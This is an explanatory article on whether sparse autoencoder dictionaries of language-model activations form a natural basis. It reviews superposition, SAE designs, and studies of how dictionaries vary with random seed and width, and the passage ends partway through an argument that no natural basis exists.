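# Whether seed and width dependence leaves any natural sparse basis for neural network activations

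## What sparse dictionaries are and what would make one natural

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. They are appealing because many dictionary entries have a readable meaning. For example, one becomes active on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. But a second SAE trained on the same network from a different random starting point (the seed), or with a dictionary of a different length (the width), learns a partly different list. This raises the question of whether any one list is a property of the network itself or each is one useful description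 among many.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. A vector of $n$ numbers is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, so each token yields a vector of 512 numbers.

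Reading such a vector one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than dimensions,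 some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up part of the others.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. The features' directions have unit length and lie at 120° to each other, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the right answer. If all three features are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no features. Two dimensions can therefore carry three features as long as the features seldom occur together. This is why superposition is linked to sparsity, which means that most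 features are absent from most inputs.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two features lie on two perpendicular neuron axes and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. They require that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

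Bricken and colleagues found another way that training can produce mixed neurons. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron to represent four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Next-token training can therefore favour the mixed neuron even in a model where only one neuron is active at a time. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build models with clean neurons and looked for features in the activations of a trained model instead.

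### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

Principal component analysis and similar methods return at most $n$ directions, which is too few if the features outnumber the dimensions. An SAE has no such limit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it as an encoder followed by a decoder. With $\mathbf{z}$ for the encoder's output, the two steps are

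$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D.$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output $\mathbf{z}$ has $m$ entries, where $m$ is the width. Each entry is the activation of one latent, and each latent has a corresponding column of $\mathbf{D}$, which is its direction in activation space. The decoder approximately reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ by scaling the columns of the active latents by their activations and adding them up. One dictionary that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, had 49,152 latents and an L0 of about 42, meaning that about 42 latents were active on an average token.

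Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse. Only some designs include the last term, for example to revive latents that have stopped firing. The loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activation, so a low loss does not show whether the network uses the directions the SAE found.

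SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The count of active latents provides no useful gradient for training, so the original method penalises the sum of the latent activations instead (the L1 penalty). This penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of the features it detects. If a single latent with a unit-length direction has to reconstruct a feature of strength $a$, its activation $f$ minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is $f = a - \lambda/2$ when the feature is strong enough to activate the latent. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations in proportion.

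A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input. This lets the analyst set the sparsity directly, but a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. Wide TopK dictionaries also tend to have many latents that never fire. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues on GPT-4 activations, in which up to 90% of latents could be dead without countermeasures, and 7% were dead with them in a dictionary of 16 million latents. Two later designs let the number of active latents vary by input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

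### Latents, features and the word "basis"

A latent is a product of a training run, and it may match a feature, a property that the network is supposed to represent, well, badly or not at all. For example, the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues detects Arabic script well but does not coincide with the property "this text is in Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Yet in their random examples it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead.

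Much of the literature uses "feature" for both things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives SAE dictionary elements as the dominant current meaning, alongside others such as the nodes of a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses the word for manipulable internal objects associated with a concept, and describes an SAE dictionary as a collection of them. Shi and colleagues distinguish latents from features. They follow the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, who warned that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

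In linear algebra, a basis of an $n$-dimensional space has exactly $n$ directions, and every vector has exactly one set of coordinates in it. A dictionary with more than $n$ directions is overcomplete and doesn't guarantee unique coordinates. With the three directions at 120°, a vector of length 1 along the first direction equals the first direction taken once. It also equals twice the first plus the second plus the third, because the three directions sum to zero. Sparsity favours the first description because it uses fewer directions. Bricken and colleagues use "basis" loosely, without requiring unique coordinates, when they speak of an "overcomplete linear basis".

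### Natural and canonical

Sparsity can determine the coordinates for a given dictionary, but choosing the dictionary is a separate problem. A natural basis is a set of directions determined by the network itself, regardless of the seed, width or sparsity the analyst chooses. The neurons of an ordinary layer meet this definition because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which singles out those axes. But these neurons mix unrelated content. It remains an open question whether some sparse and readable set of directions is also independent of the analyst's choices.

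Recurrence across training runs is evidence of such independence, but activations reflect the text as well as the network. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. The dictionary still had many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file", though the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A latent can therefore recur because of regularities in the data rather than anything the network learned.

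Leask and colleagues set a more exact standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it contains all the necessary features) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Neurons are unique, because the architecture fixes them, and complete in the sense that together they make up the whole activation. But they are not atomic, since one neuron can respond to both citations and Korean text.

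An example from Leask and colleagues shows how dictionaries can fail in the same partial way. A network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, rebuilds a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, rebuilds it with one. Both dictionaries are complete, but only the first is atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". Without its latent for triangles, the first dictionary would still be atomic but no longer complete.

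An L1 sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, each with length 1 and strength 1. For a blue square, the L1 penalty is 2 with the six-latent dictionary, which uses two latents, and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, with the nine-latent dictionary, which uses one. Both reconstruct the input perfectly. An SAE with room for nine latents could learn the six true features and leave three latents idle, but its loss would be higher. Under TopK, the outcome depends on $k$. With $k=1$, the six-latent dictionary cannot fully reconstruct the input, and with $k=2$, both dictionaries have the same loss. So even with the same network and data, the analyst's settings can determine whether an SAE learns individual features or combinations of them.

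### The hope of 2023 and four readings of what followed

In October 2023, a complete list of features looked more attainable. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their small transformer. At 512 latents, one latent covered base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. At 4,096 there were three: one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to strings that encode ASCII text. At 16,384 there were many more. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that there was "some idealized set of features" that an SAE would return if its dictionary had no size limit. If so, a narrow dictionary would summarize the true list, representing roughly the same content less specifically, and the exact width would matter little.

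They hedged the conjecture, taking "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. They allowed that a feature might have more than one dimension and that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed notion. They also saw that the refinement was more complicated than a tree, with latents merging as well as splitting from one width to the next.

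Researchers no longer expect that widening a dictionary will be enough to complete the list of features. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the seed could replace most of a large dictionary. There are four main ways to interpret these results.

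One explanation for seed and width dependence is that no natural basis exists, and that a dictionary is what Paulo and Belrose call a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Another is that the structure is compositional or exists at several scales, so dictionaries of different widths divide the same content into coarser, finer or differently combined pieces. A third is that the natural units are subspaces and curved surfaces, which single directions cover differently in each run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for low-dimensional subspaces and the latents that fail to reappear. A fourth is that a real basis exists and training recovers it with error. The task would then be to assume true underlying factors and find out when the data can identify them, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims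 to Generalise* describes as the task of causal representation learning, a neighbouring field.

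## How much a dictionary changes with its seed and its width

The four interpretations are based on the same measurements of how much two dictionaries overlap. For dictionaries that differ only in their seed, the measured overlap ranges from 30% to 94%. Much of this range arises because researchers trained different SAEs and used different criteria for a match.

### How to compare two dictionaries

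The latents of an SAE have no inherent order. Shuffling the rows of the encoder matrix and the columns of the decoder matrix in the same way changes the latents' positions but not the function the SAE computes. A researcher comparing two dictionaries therefore has to decide which latent in one corresponds to which latent in the other.

The standard measure for this is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

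The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Most studies count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance but still allows an angle of about 45° between them.

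Researchers commonly pair the latents in one of two ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share the same match. If the first dictionary has two latents for percent signs and the second has one, nearest-neighbour matching can count both as found, while the Hungarian algorithm has to pair one of them with a different latent.

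One-to-one matching is slow because its running time grows with the cube of the width. In an early blog post on seed dependence, EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo and Belrose, reported that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 latents took 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory. The choice of matching method has little effect on the results. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared latents with both methods. Gerasimov and colleagues divided the number of latents that both methods matched by the number that at least one matched, and got 0.978.

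Researchers must also choose whether to compare encoder vectors, decoder vectors or both. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test. They pair latents once by encoder and once by decoder, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings match it to the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. EleutherAI chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two pairings disagree.

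A study can report either the share of latents above the similarity threshold or the average similarity, and the two can differ a lot. If 60% of latents have a counterpart at 0.95 and the rest have one at 0.55, the average is 0.79 but only 60% are shared. The score of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported for TopK SAEs in 2025 is an average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the share of latents with a nearest neighbour above 0.7, and the share that passes the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose. To filter out collapsed latents, it excludes those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Such filters matter because dead latents left in the denominator count as mismatches.

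### Changing only the seed

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. Every run used the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training corpus in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

The first two runs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities between paired latents fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so most of the unshared latents were not close to matching. In the same experiment on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

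A latent that is missing from one other run may still appear in a third, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. Taking each of the nine SAEs in turn as the base, they found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added, although nine runs are not many for such an extrapolation.

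The ICLR 2026 version of the paper has the same three main figures as the January 2025 preprint. EleutherAI's earlier blog post gave different figures for the same layer and width, with 53% shared between two runs and 35% unshared after three runs instead of nine. The published paper does not explain the difference, but its numbers are preferable because its analysis is more complete.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared latents were noise by having Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge which of 200 sequences activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in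 citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

This example shows that a readable latent can be absent from a second dictionary trained on the same data. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers picked it for the large gap between the two scores. In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose called latents without a counterpart "orphans" and concluded that any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

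A latent's firing frequency only roughly predicts whether it will recur in other runs. The most frequent latents in the base SAE tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to have none, but a sizable number of latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents found in every run.

### What makes the overlap larger or smaller

Paulo and Belrose varied the training settings on Pythia one at a time. Overlap between seeds fell with wider dictionaries and with larger $k$, the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. Overlap was similar across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

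The effect of width is hard to interpret because a wider dictionary gets less training per latent. If $k$ and the number of tokens stay the same, doubling the width halves the average number of times each latent fires during training. Longer training raises overlap, so some of the apparent effect of width could come from insufficient training.

Wider dictionaries are not always less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on three models. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the share of latents that almost never recur rose from 6% at the smallest width to 47% at the largest. At layer 4, it fell from 14% to 5%. On GPT-2, it fell with width at layers 4 and 7 and rose slightly at layer 10.

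The effect of $k$ is more consistent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared values of 64, 128 and 256 over a range of training lengths. At 64 and 128, the stability of latents across seeds rose along an S-shaped curve with longer training, but at 256 it stayed near zero throughout. This may be because a larger $k$ gives an SAE more ways to divide the same activation among its active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that stronger sparsity leaves less freedom for the seed to matter.

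The training objective matters too. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Consistent with this, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) had found that standard SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty to reconstruct GPT-2 Small's activations, learned similar latents from different seeds.

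The second type was trained to be sparse and to keep GPT-2's output the same when the SAE's output replaced the original activation, with no requirement to reconstruct that activation. These SAEs learned quite different latents from different seeds. When Braun and colleagues also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the third type, the latents became similar across seeds again. Preserving the model's predictions therefore constrains the dictionary less than preserving the model's internal activity.

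Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the nonconvex loss function, which can have many separate low points, so training from a new starting point can end in a different one. TopK may make this worse because a tiny change in the input can switch a latent on or off. Paulo and Belrose were still surprised that the different solutions had so little in common.

Another possible cause was feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one covers the case. For example, a latent for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent. If each run absorbs different cases, the dictionaries will differ. EleutherAI initially took the frequently firing latents without a counterpart as evidence for feature splitting or absorption. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is probably not the main cause. Other researchers had found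 that absorption becomes more common with longer training and with fewer active latents, but both changes made the seeds agree more. Paulo and Belrose also checked for absorption directly and found none in these SAEs, but they used a metric designed mostly for a different part of the network.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Nine runs can show that a latent is uncommon but not how uncommon. If a latent found in one run has a 10% chance of appearing in any other run, it will be missing from all eight others 43% of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$) and will then look the same as a latent that never recurs.

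Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this chance for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of which were active on each token, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order. One SAE served as the anchor. For each of its latents, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and divided by 95:

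$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\big(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}^{(s)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\right\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the decoder direction of the anchor latent, $\mathbf{e}^{(s)}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $s$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result $\hat p_i$ is the latent's reappearance probability. They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent recurs in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most 4.

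They also compared several SAE designs on the same layer and at the same width:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
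| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 dictionaries are by far the most reproducible, but they reconstruct the activations less well. With 62 active latents, the L1 SAE explains 83.3% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with 64 explains 89.2%. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary for several sparsity levels at once, falls between them in both reproducibility and reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

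Gaining stability doesn't always mean sacrificing reconstruction quality. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents per token explains as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, and only 3.8% of its latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% for the TopK SAE. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents is also more stable than the TopK SAE with 32 and nearly matches its reconstruction quality. In both comparisons the more stable SAE uses more latents per token, so part of the apparent loss in reconstruction quality is a loss of sparsity.

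Raising the similarity threshold lowers the stable share and raises the unstable share for every design, but the ranking of the designs stays the same. A separate comparison across models in the same paper lists different figures for TopK SAEs at the same layer and width (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable latents), so differences of a few percentage points between studies don't mean much.

Few researchers have the compute to train 96 SAEs to check one dictionary, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests they may not need to. A classifier that used six statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.869 at $k=64$, meaning it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. On a dictionary from another seed, it worked almost as well as a classifier fitted to that dictionary.

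### Why the headline figures differ

The published figures for seed agreement look contradictory until one compares what each of them measures:

| Source | Model | SAE | Requirement | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
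| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 latents | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 latents | Decoder match in one other run, on average | About 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU with L1, 16,384 latents | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 81% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU with L1, pairs of equal width | Decoder match in one other dictionary | 94% |

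The share of GPT-2 TopK latents that count as stable depends on how consistently they must recur. The average reappearance probability in the 96-run experiment was about 0.75, so a new run would contain a counterpart for about three quarters of the latents. Only 52% recur in nearly every run, while about 38% recur in some runs but not others.

The 75% is the figure to compare with the 42% for Pythia, because both measure agreement with a single other run. The two experiments also differ in the model, the part of the network, the width, the amount of training and the use of encoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose varied some of these factors separately, but not all of them, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. The table shows that no single number describes the seed dependence of SAEs.

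High agreement can also come from a flaw in the comparison. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that the Gemma Scope SAEs all started from the same random seed. Researchers therefore cannot use these SAEs to measure seed dependence, and a match between two of them may partly reflect their shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about work by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

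*Aligned Training* (2026) makes a similar point about archetypal SAEs, which tie dictionary directions to examples from the training data to make them more stable. It attributes their reported gains in stability to shared initialisation, citing separate work by the same researchers. If so, the gains came from giving the SAEs the same starting point rather than from the archetypal design.

### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

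A dictionary with twice as many latents as another cannot match it latent for latent, so researchers comparing widths need to know what the extra latents do. They might represent information that the smaller dictionary misses, or only represent the same information in a different way.

Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask developed a method for telling these apart, called SAE stitching, which Leask and colleagues later extended. In the 2024 post that introduced it, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest to 1.14 in the widest, while the number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

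Stitching first compares each latent in the larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in the smaller one. The larger SAE's latent is classed as novel if their cosine similarity is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. Stitching then inserts latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, one at a time, to test whether the error goes up or down.

A short calculation shows why this test works. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of an activation that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Inserting a latent with unit direction $\mathbf{v}$ and activation $g$ changes the squared error from $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2$ to

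$$\|\mathbf{r}-g\mathbf{v}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2g\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} + g^2.$$

The error therefore falls only if $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} > g/2$, that is, if more than half of the latent's contribution was missing. If the smaller SAE had already reconstructed all of it, inserting the latent adds it a second time and raises the error by $g^2$.

The calculation also explains the threshold. Suppose the smaller SAE has one relevant latent, with a unit direction $\mathbf{u}$ at cosine similarity $c$ to $\mathbf{v}$. Its best reconstruction of $g\mathbf{v}$ is $gc\,\mathbf{u}$, which leaves $\mathbf{r}=g(\mathbf{v}-c\,\mathbf{u})$, so $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}=g(1-c^2)$. Inserting the new latent helps if $c^2<1/2$, or $c$ below about 0.71. In a real SAE, several latents overlap with $\mathbf{v}$, so the right threshold can differ. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues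 found that a threshold of 0.4 separated the helpful latents from the harmful ones better than 0.7 did.

The results for GPT-2 fit the calculation well. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, and inserting them individually reduced the error in 628 cases. The other 879 were reconstruction latents, and inserting them increased the error in 598 cases. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the error rises above average by 0.59 for the smaller SAE, which has no latent for the phrase, and by 0.29 for the larger one.

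A different random start explains little of the novelty in these SAEs' latents. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart at a threshold of 0.7. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, only 57% of the larger dictionary's latents had one. The cause would be less clear with TopK SAEs. By Paulo and Belrose's figures, more than half of the latents in a TopK dictionary can lack a counterpart even at the same width, so a latent that looks novel in a wider dictionary might only reflect a new seed.

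### Adding and swapping latents

Novel latents can be added directly to the smaller dictionary. Adding all 657 reduced its error by almost 10% and also raised L0, since each added latent is active on some inputs. Reconstruction latents have to replace the latents they overlap with. To find these overlaps, Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded 0.7, then grouped the linked latents. In each group, they replaced the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger one's. Adding the novel latents and then making all the swaps converts one dictionary into the next step by step, and they did this for widths from 768 up to 12,288.

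Swaps almost always lowered L0, but their effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report in their main text that swaps improve reconstruction on average, but in their appendix and the original post, most individual swaps make it worse. Both can be true if the swaps that help have larger effects than those that hurt, or if swaps work better in combination than alone. The total errors suggest that swaps help overall. A 10% reduction from the novel latents would bring the error of the smallest SAE from 2.72 to about 2.45, but the next dictionary has an error of 2.22, and the swaps together presumably account for most of the remaining difference.

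The groups show three patterns. In some, the two dictionaries have nearly the same latent. For example, the 768-latent and 1,536-latent dictionaries each have a latent for the word "with", with a similarity of 0.99 between them. Other groups show feature splitting, in which one latent in the smaller dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in the larger. In the third pattern, a latent in the larger dictionary is close to several in the smaller one, which suggests that it combines them.

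Swaps lower L0, which suggests that wider dictionaries combine old latents as well as splitting them. If a latent for mathematical text splits into one for algebra and one for geometry, a passage on algebra still activates one latent, so L0 stays the same. L0 falls when one latent replaces a combination of others, as in the blue-square example. Leask and colleagues found more direct evidence that latents combine by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first.

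A wider dictionary therefore differs from a narrower one by more than its added entries. The 2024 post also tested keeping only the additions, by collecting novel latents from successively wider dictionaries and retraining the decoder along the way. The resulting 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the original dictionary of 98,304. However, the comparison favors the combined dictionary, which was built without the swaps that lower L0. At 10,485 latents, it already had about 110 active on an average token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of 12,288, and any SAE's error can easily be reduced by allowing more active latents.

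## The view that no natural basis exists

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well and still contain different latents. One response is to deny that either is the network's natural basis. On this pragmatic view, a dictionary is a tool the analyst chooses, and its value depends on what the analyst can do with it.

Paulo and Belrose gave the best-known statement of the view. They noted that hoping to list every feature in a model seems to assume that the network has a unique, objective decomposition, and they designed their seed experiments to test that assumption. They concluded that feature discovery is a search for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space into categories", which analysts can then cut up further. They also denied that an SAE's latents are an exhaustive and universal list of the features the model uses. That denial is about what SAEs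 find, and it leaves open whether the network has features of its own.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovery and defines a feature as a single dimension of a layer's output vector. By that definition, every latent in every dictionary is a feature, because the latents are the dimensions of the SAE's hidden layer. The definition does not address which latents belong to the network.

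In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a song that mocks both SAEs and their rivals, Potts (2026) argues that even perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would not determine an SAE's features uniquely, which makes it hard to say what the "true" features are. He also describes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post led by Neel Nanda, which argued that the plan to reverse-engineer large models completely had not advanced its near-term goals enough. Someone who believes in a natural basis could accept that argument, since it is about research priorities. Potts remarks that researchers gave this very ambitious plan only about four years.

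### Smith's case against a complete list of features

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a broader argument in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), before the main seed experiments appeared. Smith accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent many things as directions in activation space. Smith doubts the strong form, which is that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions, and also doubts many researchers' assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Together, the strong form and this assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model.

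Smith first questions the idea of a single meaning. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "dog" and "greyhound" should both be on the list of features. A larger dictionary doesn't resolve this, because an SAE with no limit on its width could use one latent for each data point. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and cannot see why that is the opposite of a number system. A direction can also have a clear function without a meaning that is visible in the text, just as a program's loop counter matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

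Smith's other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. If a chess program looks up a stored rule for how a knight may move, something in the program still has to apply that rule. If applying it meant looking up another rule, that rule would have to be applied too, and so on. At some point the program must act correctly without a further representation that tells it how. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no internal variable that holds the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model, but the example shows that a system can compute something without representing it as a feature.

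These arguments count more against a complete list of features than against a unique one. Even if much of a network's computation is tacit, the network could still have one definite set of directions for whatever it represents explicitly. In a later review of the essay, Smith called the regress argument probably fatal to versions of the hypothesis that give each direction a single meaning. He found the claim that directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, more defensible, though he remained sceptical of that too. He now considers SAEs useful mainly as an "approximation and exploratory tool".

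### From disagreement to non-existence

Seed and width dependence suggest a shorter argument, which targets uniqueness directly:

1. Equally good dictionaries of the same activations disagree.
2. Nothing in the data favours one of these dictionaries over the others.
3. Therefore none of them is the network's own, and the network has no natural basis.

The claim that the dictionaries are equally good is more plausible across seeds than across widths. Runs that differ only in their seed have the same objective, data and number of latents, whereas a wider dictionary usually reconstructs the activations better. But reconstruction error cannot identify the right width, because the error can keep falling until the dictionary has memorised the data.

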